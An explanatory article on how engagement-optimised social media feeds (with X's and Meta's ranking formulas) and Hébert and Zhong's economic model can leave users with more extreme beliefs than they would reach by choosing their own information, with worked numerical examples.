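# Belief polarisation under engagement-optimised content, compared with users who choose their own information

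## What feeds are built to maximise, and how information changes beliefs

Most large social media platforms are free and make their money from advertising, so they earn more when users give them more attention. The platform chooses what each user sees next, while the user decides only when to stop looking and act on what she has learned, for instance by voting. Economists who study this arrangement ask whether a platform that profits from attention leaves users with different beliefs from those they would reach by choosing their own information.

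Benjamin Hébert and Weijie Zhong, two economists at Stanford, give the fullest theoretical answer in *Engagement Maximization* (2026). They find that the feed's users can end up with more extreme beliefs, which is not the same as disagreeing more with one another. They start from a dilemma that every such platform faces. Users who see the most useful content straight away are satisfied and leave, so they see fewer ads, but users who expect never to find anything useful don't open the app.

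### How a ranked feed scores a post

A ranked feed is a list of posts that software sorts separately for each user, mostly by how she is likely to react to them. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, explains that Facebook's system first gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, and a light model cuts these to about 500. Other models then predict what she will do with each post, such as scroll past it or click a link to an outside website and stay there for a certain time. These predictions draw on records such as how many seconds she spent on status updates in the past fortnight. The system combines the predictions into a relevance score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. (Suggested posts and advertisements come from separate systems.) The score also draws on surveys in which Meta asks people whether a post was "worth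 your time" and uses their answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile.

Meta's page does not give the weight of each prediction. X, the former Twitter, has published both its formula and its weights. In a description of its code from May 2026, X lists the actions that its model predicts, among them liking, replying, clicking, watching a video, lingering on a post and reporting it. The score is then a weighted sum:

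score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × probability that this user takes it)

The design predates the current company. Twitter released a formula of this kind, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* described as the first that any major social media platform had published.

X added the working weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report to the moderators. These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one particular viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done. X's developers added a note to the code to explain this after some readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times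 rarer than likes, so they would have almost no effect without a very large weight.

This example of such a formula uses X's weights and invented probabilities. A user has a 10% chance of liking a pleasant post, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, so its score from these three actions is 0.050 + 0.050 − 0.012, or about 0.09. An argumentative post has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so its score is 0.020 + 0.150 − 0.023, or about 0.15. The argumentative post ranks higher in the feed, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it.

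The weights change over time. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, reports that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the August code also gave a post 0.004 points for each second the model predicted the user would spend on it. In October Elon Musk, who owns X, announced work on better predictions of viewing time and of which posts people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained how much weight these predictions would have relative to the existing ones.

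X's list of actions does not include changes in belief. Beliefs affect such a score only indirectly, because what a user has learned so far affects whether she keeps scrolling. Hébert and Zhong therefore set aside likes and replies and use a simpler engagement metric (the measure of attention that earns the platform its money). In their leading case, this metric is the amount of information the user takes in, which is equivalent to the time she spends learning.

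### A voter and two policies

Suppose a voter has to choose between two policies, A and B, and does not know which is better. The *state* is which policy is in fact better. Her *belief* is the probability she gives to each possible state, and her *prior* is her belief before she opens the app, here 50:50. She gains one unit of value if she votes for the better policy and loses one if she votes for the worse. She also loses two units for each unit of time she spends learning. These payoffs come from an example by Hébert and Zhong (2024) in an earlier version of *Engagement Maximization*.

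A *signal* is any item of content that can change her belief. Suppose she reads an article by a writer who backs the better policy 73% of the time, whichever policy that is, and the article backs A. Bayes's rule gives the probability she should now attach to A. It takes the chance that A is better and the writer backs it, and divides that by the total chance of seeing the writer back A:

(0.5 × 0.73) ÷ (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

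Each independent article of this quality multiplies the odds on the policy it backs by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. A second article in favour of A would raise her probability for A to about 0.88. If the second article favoured B instead, her probability would return to 0.5, where it started.

After any item she can stop and vote, or read on. Her *stopping belief* is the belief she holds when she stops. If her stopping belief in A is 0.73, voting for A gains her an average of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 units, compared with an average of zero at 50:50. Whether that gain justifies the reading depends on how long the reading takes.

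Before she reads the first article, she cannot say which way it will move her. She has an even chance of ending at 0.73 and an even chance of ending at 0.27, and the average of the two is 0.5, her present belief. The same holds for every signal, lopsided ones included. Multiply the probability of each possible signal by the belief in A that it would produce, add up the products, and the sum is the prior:

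sum over signals s of P(s) × P(A given s) = sum over s of P(A and s) = P(A)

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. Intuitively, a voter's beliefs should behave this way, because a voter who expected to be surer of A tomorrow would already have a reason to be surer of A today.

Slanted content obeys the rule too. Suppose an outlet always backs A when A is better, and still backs A 60% of the time when B is better. A voter who starts with a belief of 0.5 that A is better expects the outlet to back A 80% of the time. Because she knows about the slant, an endorsement of A raises her belief only to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. In the other 20% of cases the outlet backs B, which it would never do if A were better, so her belief drops to zero. Her average belief is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0, which is still 0.5. But she votes for A whenever her belief is above 0.5,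 which happens 80% of the time. Content with a known slant therefore cannot push her belief in a predictable direction, but it can make one vote more likely than the other.

"Honest" in that sentence means that the user understands the process that selects what she sees, even if individual items are slanted. A reader who mistook the slanted outlet for the even-handed writer would move to 0.73 after each endorsement of A and to 0.27 after each endorsement of B. Her belief would then average about 0.64, a predictable push towards A. Hébert and Zhong assume that the user does not make this mistake, which is a strong assumption about people scrolling through a feed whose weights change every few weeks.

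The martingale property is also compatible with learning the truth, because it averages over both states, weighted by the voter's own prior. An observer who already knew that A was better would expect the even-handed writer's article to raise the voter's belief that A is better from 0.5 to about 0.61 on average.

So a platform can't change the average of its users' beliefs if they understand how it works, but it can choose how far those beliefs spread out before users stop. The voter's belief might end at either 0.73 or 0.27, or at either 0.92 or 0.08, and the average is 0.5 in both cases.

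### Entropy and the limit on learning

To compare those two outcomes one needs a measure of how much she has learned. The usual one is Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. For a belief q in policy A it is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is highest at 50:50 and zero when she is certain either way. In Hébert and Zhong's example 0.73 is the belief at which the voter would stop if she chose her own information, and 0.92 is one to which a platform could take her while she still found the wait just worth it. (The exact values are 0.731 and 0.916, and the table uses those.)

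| Belief in the favoured policy | Entropy | Fall in entropy from 50:50 | Average wait for a signal this strong, at a capacity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | none |
| 0.73 | 0.582 | 0.111 | 0.11 units of time |
| 0.92 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.40 units of time |

The first rise in probability, from 0.50 to 0.73, removes 0.111 of entropy. The second, from 0.73 to 0.92, is smaller but removes 0.293, more than two and a half times as much.

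The last column of the table depends on *processing capacity*, the upper limit on how much information a user can take in per unit of time. Hébert and Zhong express it as a cap on how fast her entropy can fall:

expected fall in entropy over a period ≤ capacity × length of the period

The cap applies to the expected fall in entropy because a single item can raise the voter's entropy, as the article for B did when it moved her belief from 0.73 back to 0.5. On average, though, entropy never rises. Its curve bulges upwards, so when a signal can move her belief to either side of where it was, the average entropy at the new beliefs is lower than it was before. The general model also allows measures of uncertainty other than Shannon's, as long as they have the same kind of curvature.

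Suppose now that signals arrive at random moments, and that nothing she sees in between affects her belief. With a capacity of 1, the average number of signals per unit of time, multiplied by the fall in entropy from each, cannot exceed 1. Signals strong enough to take her to 0.73 can arrive at most about nine times per unit of time (1 ÷ 0.111), and signals that take her to 0.92 only about two and a half times (1 ÷ 0.404). A feed therefore cannot cover every topic in depth at once. It can cover many topics thinly, so that something relevant to her vote turns up soon, or cover a few in depth and risk showing her nothing useful for a while.

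This limit makes the question about beliefs worth asking. Hébert and Zhong point out that in related models without it, the user learns the whole truth as soon as a signal arrives. She is therefore certain when she stops, and the platform cannot make her belief more extreme than she would have liked.

### Where the question came from

The oldest piece is sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It is a theory of when an inspector who checks goods one by one has seen enough to accept or reject the batch. The inspector can't choose the kind of observation, only when to stop. Around 2003, Christopher Sims brought Shannon's measure into economics with *rational inattention*, a theory in which people have limited capacity and choose what to use it on. In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a sender with an interest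 in the outcome designs the signal. A receiver who understands the design updates on the signal and acts, much as the voter does with the slanted outlet. Hébert and Michael Woodford, and separately Zhong, then studied a single person who chooses over time both what to learn and when to stop. Hébert and Zhong's joint paper, which first appeared in 2022 and is forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*, divides those choices between a platform and a user. The platform chooses the information, aiming only to maximise engagement regardless of how the user votes, and the user chooses when to stop. They compare the result with that of a user who makes both choices herself, with the same processing capacity and the same cost of time.

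## How a user learns when she chooses both the information and when to stop

Hébert and Zhong use the voter who makes both choices herself as a *user-chosen benchmark*. She can pick any signal within her capacity, however strong or slanted, and the benchmark is the best that a voter with her prior and capacity could do for herself. Real readers can't order an article of exactly the strength they want at the moment they want it, and they may not choose well even from what they have.

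### From a plan over time to a choice of stopping beliefs

The voter wants the highest expected value of acting, minus the cost of the time she spends:

E[û(q_τ)] − κ × E[τ]

Here τ (tau) is the time at which she stops, and q_τ is her stopping belief. The function û(q), "u-hat", is the value of the best action at belief q, and κ (kappa) is the cost of each unit of time. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities she assigns to them.

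At every moment the user can choose any signal, and her choice can depend on everything she has read so far. *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time* (Hébert and Woodford, 2019) proves that her problem has the same solution as a much simpler one, in which she chooses only the beliefs at which she will stop.

The proof rests on the capacity limit. Her entropy can fall on average by at most χ (chi), her capacity, in each unit of time. If she starts with entropy H(q0), where q0 is her prior, and stops with an average entropy of E[H(q)], then the average time she needs is at least the total fall divided by the capacity:

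E[τ] ≥ (H(q0) − E[H(q)]) ÷ χ

A plan that wastes no capacity takes exactly this long. So she can replace the time in her objective with the fall in entropy, and her problem becomes:

maximise E[û(q) − (κ/χ) × (H(q0) − H(q))]

She maximises this over all distributions of stopping beliefs whose average is her prior, as the martingale property requires. (Hébert and Zhong write the last bracket as H(q) − H(q0), because their H is the negative of entropy.) Time now enters the problem only through κ/χ, which is her loss from the time it takes to remove one unit of entropy. If her loss per unit of time (κ) and her capacity (χ) both doubled, she would reach the same stopping beliefs in half the time.

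She can reach any distribution of stopping beliefs she picks, for example by waiting for a single signal that takes her straight to one of those beliefs. The signal arrives at a random time, at the highest rate her capacity allows. Her belief doesn't change until then, so she remains in the position she started from and has the same reason to continue as she had to start.

The result requires the cost of delay to be a constant amount per unit of time. She must not also discount the payoff from acting, that is, value it less the later it comes. Hébert and Woodford defend this assumption by arguing that many decisions take seconds or minutes, over which ordinary discounting is negligible. The result also requires the measure of uncertainty to belong to a certain family, of which Shannon entropy is the best-known member.

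### The voter's best plan

In the example of the two policies, time costs the voter 2 per unit and her capacity is 1, so the price of information is 2. If she stops at a belief of q in the policy she favours, her vote is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. This table shows what she would get from stopping at different beliefs.

| Stopping belief in the favoured policy | Value of the vote | Average wait | Cost of the wait | Net gain |
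|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.39 | −0.39 |

The best of these is 0.73. Certainty is worse than voting at once, which would give her zero on average.

She stops when the gain from learning slightly more equals its cost. Each extra percentage point of belief adds 0.02 to the value of her vote, whatever her current belief. The cost of that point rises as she becomes surer, because entropy falls at a rate equal to the natural logarithm of her odds. At a price of 2, the point costs her 0.02 × ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is her belief in A. This equals the gain when the logarithm is 1, which means odds of e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1) and a belief of e/(1 + e), or 0.731. By symmetry, she also stops when her belief in A has fallen to 0.269. On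 average, she waits 0.11 units of time and has a net gain of 0.24.

The user never needs more than two stopping beliefs here, because she has only two ways to vote. If she stopped at two different beliefs that both led her to vote for A, she would have used capacity to tell them apart without changing her vote.

In the benchmark, how extreme the voter's belief is when she stops depends on what she has at stake and what her time is worth. With these payoffs, the best log odds at which to stop are 2χ/κ. If her time were worth 1 per unit instead of 2, she would read until her belief reached 0.88, which would take about 0.33 units of time, and she would be better off. A person who cares about a question and has plenty of time will rationally end up with strong views on it.

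### Why her prior does not change where she stops

A voter who starts at 0.6 in favour of A, with the same payoffs and costs, stops at 0.731 or 0.269, the same two beliefs as a voter who starts at 0.5. What she can gain from further reading and how fast she can learn depend on her current belief, not on how she reached it. A voter who has read her way from 0.5 to 0.6 is in the same position as one who started at 0.6, so they should stop at the same beliefs.

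The prior does affect how likely she is to stop at each belief. Her average stopping belief must equal her prior of 0.6, so she has a 72% chance of stopping at 0.731 and a 28% chance of stopping at 0.269. Her average wait is also shorter, 0.09 instead of 0.11, and learning adds only 0.08 to what she would get from voting for A at once. This gain shrinks to zero as her prior approaches 0.731, and above that she votes without reading. As long as her prior lies between the two stopping beliefs, changing it doesn't change them. Economists call this property *locally invariant posteriors*, where a posterior is the belief a person holds after a signal.

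People with different priors do not necessarily come to agree, even when they choose their information as well as anyone could. If A is in fact better, a voter who starts with a 0.6 belief that A is better ends up voting for A about 87% of the time, while a voter who starts at 0.4 does so only about 52% of the time. The second voter needs more evidence than the first to reach the belief at which she would back A, and less to reach the one at which she would back B.

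The fixed stopping beliefs depend on what she is trying to find out. The voter in the example already knows how much is at stake and wants to know only which policy is better. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) studies a person who must also learn how much better one option is, and who can choose when to stop but not her source of information. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, she infers that the two options are about equally good and becomes willing to settle for weaker evidence. This fits a pattern in many choice experiments, in which people who take longer are less likely to pick the option they usually pick. By contrast, the voter with fixed stopping beliefs would be right 73% of the time however long she took.

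### Gradual and sudden learning

The formula determines the beliefs at which the voter stops, but not how she reaches them. She could wait for one strong article, or read many weak ones that move her belief up and down until it reaches 0.731 or 0.269. Both routes take 0.11 units of time on average.

They take equally long because the reductions in entropy from each step can be added together. Suppose she first reads something weak, which moves her from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4 and removes 0.020 of entropy. Moving from there to 0.731 or 0.269 removes another 0.091. The total is 0.111, the same as for the direct jump, and any other intermediate steps would give the same total.

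Hébert and Woodford show that this is a special feature of entropy and measures like it. Under some other measures, small steps take less effort than large ones, so the user has to learn gradually. They also proved that no well-behaved measure makes large jumps take strictly less effort. When a user could learn either gradually or in large jumps, an observer cannot tell from her choices which she did, because the stopping beliefs and their probabilities are the same. The observer could tell only from how long she takes.

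Waiting for a single decisive signal and learning gradually differ in how much the time to an answer varies. *Time preference and information acquisition* (Zhong, 2017) works through the case of a person who starts at 50:50 and wants to know the answer for certain. It uses a slightly different measure of uncertainty and a learning capacity at which reaching certainty takes one unit of time on average. A decisive signal may come at once or very late, while gradual learning gives times closer to the average. A third method accumulates evidence so that it always takes exactly one unit. If each unit of delay lowers her payoff by the same amount, only the average time matters and she is indifferent between the three. If she discounts future payoffs, she prefers more variable times, because an early answer gains her more than an equally late one loses. With a prize worth 1 and a discount rate of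 1, the decisive signal is worth 0.50, gradual learning 0.46 and the fixed-time method 0.37.

*Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition* (Zhong, 2022) has a fuller model in which such an impatient person also chooses what to learn. She looks for a rare signal that would confirm what she already finds most likely and be strong enough for her to act on at once. An earlier draft (Zhong, 2019) gives the example of a firm comparing new technologies. The firm puts the most promising one through a test that is hard to pass, and adopts it as soon as it passes. Every week without a pass makes the firm a little less confident, and it responds with stricter and rarer tests. The person in the model seeks confirmation but rarely finds it, so most of the time she becomes less sure of her view.

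### Choosing between slanted outlets

The benchmark voter can have any signal she is able to process, whereas *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) limits the reader to two outlets with opposite slants. She divides her attention between them for as long as she likes. The A-leaning outlet backs A unless it has conclusive proof that B is better, and the B-leaning outlet backs B unless it has conclusive proof that A is better. Readers know how each outlet is slanted and allow for it.

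A reader who hopes to prove that A is better therefore has to read the B-leaning outlet, because only its support for A is conclusive. As long as that outlet keeps supporting B, her confidence in A falls. The A-leaning outlet usually makes her slightly more confident in A, but occasionally proves that B is better.

Che and Mierendorff first illustrate the choice with a voter who reads in separate rounds. Each round lowers the voter's payoff by 0.125, while a right vote adds 1 and a wrong vote subtracts 1. If the policy an outlet leans against is actually better, the outlet has an 85% chance of finding the proof in each round. The options work out as follows for a voter who starts with a 0.7 probability that policy A is better.

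| Plan | Chance of a wrong vote | Average cost of reading | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at once | 30% | 0 | 0.40 |
| One round of the A-leaning outlet | 4.5% | 0.125 | 0.785 |
| One round of the B-leaning outlet | 10.5% | 0.125 | 0.665 |
| Up to two rounds of the A-leaning outlet | 0.7% | 0.218 | 0.768 |
| Up to two rounds of the B-leaning outlet | 1.6% | 0.176 | 0.793 |

If she has time for only one round, she should read the outlet on her own side. If it finds no proof for B, she votes for A, and her only possible mistake is voting for A when B is better, which she thought unlikely to begin with. If she instead reads the B-leaning outlet and it finds no proof for A, her belief in A drops to 0.26 and she votes for B. She is then mistaken if A is better, which she initially thought more likely.

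With two rounds available, the B-leaning outlet is a slightly better choice for the user. She thinks A is probably better, so this outlet gives her a 60% chance of finding proof for A in the first round and stopping there. The A-leaning outlet gives her only a 26% chance of finding proof. If she finds none, her belief in A rises to 0.94, and a second round is no longer worthwhile.

In this example, what a voter reads depends on how sure she is at the start. Voters whose belief in A is between 0.27 and 0.73 start with the outlet that leans against them. Those between 0.73 and 0.93, or between 0.07 and 0.27, read the outlet on their own side for one round and then vote. Those above 0.93 or below 0.07 vote without reading.

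The same pattern holds when reading is continuous and has no deadline, and the trade-off between speed and accuracy is easier to see there. A voter who reads her own side grows more confident as long as no contrary proof appears, until she is sure enough to vote without proof. She knows in advance the maximum time this can take, but she will sometimes vote for the wrong policy. If she reads the other side and finds no proof, she grows less confident, until she is undecided enough to split her time equally between the two outlets. From then on, her belief stays the same until she finds proof. She will never vote for the wrong policy this way, but she may wait a very long time.

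A fairly convinced voter chooses her own side's outlet because it quickly brings her to the belief at which she would vote, and certainty would add little. An undecided voter would take longer to reach that point, so her own side's outlet saves her less time, and certainty is worth more to her. She therefore prefers the slower, more accurate route, provided that she places a low enough value on her time or the outlets are informative enough. When voters value their time more, moderates also turn to their own side's outlet. When they value it more still, nobody reads.

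These choices can polarise a population. Suppose that A is better and that reading takes enough effort for everyone to choose the outlet on their own side. Voters who favour A gradually become surer of it and vote for it. Some of those who favour B come across the proof for A and change their minds completely, while the rest become surer of B and vote for it. Che and Mierendorff measure the dispersion of beliefs as the gap between the median belief among those on A's side of the middle and the median among those on B's side, and they prove that this gap grows. Every reader has picked the outlet that suits her best, and the result is an echo chamber. When reading takes little effort, the moderates who read the other side all eventually learn the truth.

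This differs from the benchmark result, where every voter who reads at all has the same 73% chance of voting correctly by her own standards. The difference comes from the signals available. The benchmark voter can choose a signal of middling strength in either direction, and the capacity that a given signal uses up depends on what she already believes. Che and Mierendorff's reader has the same two outlets, which require the same attention whatever she believes, so she can adjust only which one she reads and for how long. Zhong argues that this limited choice also explains why a fairly convinced reader in their model looks for evidence against her own view. She would prefer frequent, weaker confirmation, but no outlet offers it. The limited choice seems more realistic for someone choosing among newspapers, while the wider one is closer to what a platform with millions of posts could offer.

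### Self-chosen information and lasting division

The idea that a reasonable person might prefer a biased source is older than social media. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004) starts from the observation that it takes strong evidence to overturn a strong belief, so an adviser who recommends B on weak evidence is of little use to someone who strongly favours A. With the numbers above, a voter who gives A a probability of 0.9 would still give it 0.57, and vote for it, after the B-leaning outlet backed B. No report from that outlet could change her vote in one round. An adviser who leans towards A is more useful to her because he would recommend B only on strong evidence, and she should then listen.

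Suen's advisers give coarse advice, meaning that clients hear the recommendation but not all the evidence behind it. A like-minded adviser usually recommends what his client already favours, which strengthens her belief. For instance, the voter at 0.7 who reads the A-leaning outlet has a 74.5% chance of rising to 0.94 and a 25.5% chance of falling to zero. Suen adds that this process slows learning and that the bias can become permanent if information is costly, presumably because people stop asking before the rare contrary recommendation arrives.

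*Inattention and belief polarization* (Nimark and Sundaresan, 2019) describes similar forces in a model where people design their own signals instead of using ready-made advisers. They choose signals that are more likely to reinforce what they already believe. As they become surer, they choose less informative signals, and beyond a certain point they choose signals that carry no information. A conference version of the paper (Nimark, 2018) calls these two tendencies the *confirmation effect* and the *complacency effect*. Together they explain how people can keep disagreeing about a factual question as data accumulate.

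The benchmark voter shows some of both. With a prior of 0.6, she has a 72% chance of ending up surer of A. She also reads less the surer she is at the start, with an average wait of 0.11 at a prior of 0.5, 0.03 at 0.7 and zero at 0.75. Two voters with priors of 0.2 and 0.8 would read nothing, so they would always disagree.

*The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents* (Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli, 2024) reports that even people who start with identical beliefs can move apart if they differ in how much they value what they already have. In a simple example, a new policy may be worth 0, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely, and is actually worth 0.5. One person's present situation is worth 0.75 to her, so she only needs to know whether the policy is worth 1. She learns that it is not, and her estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Another person's situation is worth 0.25 to her, so she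 only needs to know whether the policy is worth 0. She learns that it is not, and her estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Both started with the correct estimate, and true answers to the questions that mattered to them moved them away from it. A laboratory experiment by Novák and his colleagues supported their model's predictions.

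## What a platform sends when it is paid for attention

In this version of the model, a platform chooses the voter's information, and she decides only when to stop. The rest matches the user-chosen benchmark, with two policies, a prior of 50:50, a capacity of 1 and a time cost of 2 per unit. The platform's revenue is proportional to the information she takes in before she stops and does not depend on how she votes. Hébert and Zhong assume that the platform knows exactly what a correct vote and a unit of time are worth to her, and that she understands how it selects content.

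The platform could send the user the signals she would have chosen herself. She would then leave after 0.11 units of time on average, with a net gain of 0.24. The platform would earn the most by making her certain, but she would have to give up time worth 1.39 for a vote worth 1, so she would never open the app. The most profitable plan lies between these two and leaves her only just willing to stay.

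### From two limits to one

The voter's freedom to leave limits how long the platform can keep her. She will not start unless the expected improvement in her vote covers the cost of her time:

E[û(q)] − û(q0) ≥ κ × E[τ]

As before, û(q) is the value of the best vote at stopping belief q, q0 is her prior, κ is her cost per unit of time and τ is the time at which she stops. Her capacity, χ, works in the other direction. As in the benchmark, it sets a minimum wait for a given amount of information:

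H(q0) − E[H(q)] ≤ χ × E[τ]

The average wait therefore has a maximum, which depends on how useful the information is to her, and a minimum, which depends on how much information there is. A plan is feasible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum:

(κ/χ) × (H(q0) − E[H(q)]) ≤ E[û(q)] − û(q0)

The left side is the value of the time she spends if the platform wastes none of it, and the right side is what she gains from a better vote. A voter who chose her own information would maximise the right side minus the left. The platform only has to keep the left side from exceeding the right.

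This condition compares staying until the signals have had their full effect with never opening the app. It ignores the option of leaving partway through, so it is easier to meet than the platform's actual condition. Hébert and Zhong solve this easier problem first, which gives an upper limit on engagement. They then find a plan that reaches the limit and never gives the user a reason to leave early.

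### The weight on engagement

In the easier problem, the platform chooses the stopping beliefs that bring the largest average fall in entropy, subject to that one condition. The standard method for such problems is to give the platform's aim a weight, λ (lambda), and add it to the voter's own objective:

maximise E[û(q) − (κ/χ) × (H(q0) − H(q)) + λ × (H(q0) − H(q))]

The first two terms are what the voter would maximise in the benchmark. The last term is engagement, and λ converts it into units of her payoff. The general model allows a different engagement metric in that term, for instance how much she learns from advertisements. Here the platform earns from the same information that takes up her capacity, so the two bracketed terms combine:

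maximise E[û(q) − (κ/χ − λ) × (H(q0) − H(q))]

This is the benchmark problem with a smaller penalty on information, so the platform takes the user to the stopping beliefs she would have chosen herself if she valued her time less.

In the example the price of information falls from 2 to 2 − λ. The voter's best stopping point then moves from log odds of 1 to log odds of 2/(2 − λ), which means a belief in the favoured policy of

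p = e^(2/(2 − λ)) ÷ (1 + e^(2/(2 − λ)))

If λ were zero, this would be the benchmark's 0.731. The platform wants λ to be as high as the voter will tolerate, because any gain she still has is room for more engagement. At the optimum her gain is exactly zero, so the value of her vote equals the cost of the wait:

2p − 1 = 2 × (ln 2 − H(p))

Hébert and Zhong give the formula for p but say only that λ lies between 0 and 2. Solving the two equations numerically gives p as about 0.924 and λ as about 1.20. The voter stops where she would have chosen to stop if her time had cost her 0.80 per unit instead of 2. The next table, also calculated from their formulas, shows how her gain shrinks as she approaches that point.

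| Stopping belief in the favoured policy | Signals per unit of time | Average wait | Value of the vote | Net gain to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 (benchmark) | 9.0 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 0.850 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.916 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 0.924 (platform's best) | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.950 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.90 | −0.09 |

In an earlier version of the paper, Hébert and Zhong used the row for 0.916 to show the platform's reasoning. These rarer, stronger signals already give the platform much more engagement than the benchmark, and the voter still gains 0.02 by waiting, so the platform can make them slightly rarer and stronger still. It reaches its limit at 0.924, or 0.076 if the evidence favours B, where the average wait is 3.8 times as long as in the benchmark, and the voter would never start if it aimed for 0.95.

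The zero gain depends on the assumption that full certainty takes time worth more to the user than the certainty. If this voter's time cost were 1 instead of 2, she would be willing to wait for certainty. She would spend time worth 0.69 on a vote worth 1, for a gain of 0.31, compared with 0.43 if she chose her own information. The platform could not take the remaining 0.31 because she would have nothing left to learn. A platform that earned from her time whether or not she was learning could take that too, by sending nothing for part of the time.

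### Dilution

The plan that reaches the upper limit is a *dilution*. Most of the time the platform sends nothing relevant to the voter's decision. At random moments, on average 2.4 times per unit of time, it sends a signal strong enough to move her belief straight to 0.924 or 0.076. She stops and votes as soon as the first signal arrives.

Hébert and Zhong compare this to a feed that covers a few topics in depth. Short, somewhat relevant posts on many topics would help the user sooner, so she would leave sooner.

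She keeps scrolling through content that tells her nothing because she would do no better by leaving. Suppose she has waited 0.3 units of time without a signal. Signals arrive at the same rate whether A or B is better, so the silence has taught her nothing and her belief is still 0.5. The rate is also constant over time, so her expected remaining wait is still 0.42, the same as when she started. She has already lost 0.6 by waiting, and she can't recover it by leaving. If she leaves now, she votes at 50:50 and gets zero on average. If she stays, she expects to spend another 0.85 worth of time and then cast a vote worth 0.85, which also nets zero.

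The same balance holds over any short period. In the next hundredth of a unit of time, she has a 2.4% chance of receiving a signal worth 0.85 to her. That chance is worth 0.02, which equals the value of the time she spends.

This is the main step in Hébert and Zhong's proof. A user who plans to leave early gives up a position worth at least as much as leaving, because it is the same position that made her willing to start. So no rule for leaving early can beat waiting for the signal. In the example she is indifferent between leaving and staying, and the model assumes that she stays. The platform could give her a definite reason to stay by making each signal very slightly weaker, which would leave capacity to send signals slightly more often.

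The user leaves once the signal arrives. Her belief is then 0.924, which is surer than she would have chosen to be, and no further information she could process is worth the time it would take. The platform makes her wait so long for the signal because it loses her once she receives it.

Zhong proved that a dilution makes the waiting time at least as variable as any other way of reaching the same stopping beliefs at full capacity. The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, as do the lifetimes of radioactive atoms. Half of all voters in the example's position would have their answer within 0.29 units of time, but one in ten would wait longer than 0.98 and spend time worth at least 1.95 on a vote worth 0.85.

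### Undecided users wait longest

In the benchmark, the voter stops at a belief of 0.731 or 0.269 for any prior between the two. When the platform chooses the information, her stopping beliefs depend on her prior. Hébert and Zhong plot the whole curve, and their formulas give these values.

| Prior belief in A | Gain she would have in the benchmark | Stopping beliefs with the platform | Average wait with the platform | Average wait in the benchmark |
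|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.924 and 0.076 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.850 and 0.150 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.761 and 0.239 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

In this model, the users who start closest to the middle move furthest from it. An undecided voter has the most to gain from information, so the platform can make her wait the longest and give her the strongest signals before she has nothing left to gain. Someone whose belief starts at 0.7 gains almost nothing from reading even if she picks the content herself, and the platform can move her only slightly further than she would have gone on her own. If her belief starts above 0.731, the platform can't hold her attention at all.

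### Why freedom to leave does not help her

The voter at 50:50 ends up no better off, on average, than if she had no access to information. She votes correctly 92% of the time instead of 50%, but the value of the time she spends offsets the whole improvement. Compared with the benchmark, the platform's signals add 0.39 to the value of her vote but take up an extra 0.63 worth of her time. The net loss of 0.24 equals what she would have gained by choosing her own information.

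Being able to leave guarantees only that the user does no worse than she would without the platform. A competing source that offered something closer to the benchmark would protect her better, but this model has only one source. As long as she strictly prefers staying to leaving, the platform can make its signals a little rarer and stronger without losing her.

The user cannot do better by paying attention selectively either. In the earlier version, Hébert and Zhong considered a user who skims or ignores some of the content. If she ignores content relevant to her decision, she waits just as long and learns less. If she ignores irrelevant content, the relevant signals do not arrive any sooner, because the platform decides when to send them.

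The waste arises because the platform earns from users' attention instead of charging them money. Hébert and Zhong note in the same version of the paper that a platform able to charge its users would offer the signals they like best, because people would pay the most for those. Our voter would pay up to 0.24 for the benchmark signals. A platform that earns only from attention has to lengthen her visit to earn more, and a longer visit is worth less to her than the attention it takes. They add that free platforms have far more users than news providers that charge, and that their model does not cover this advantage.

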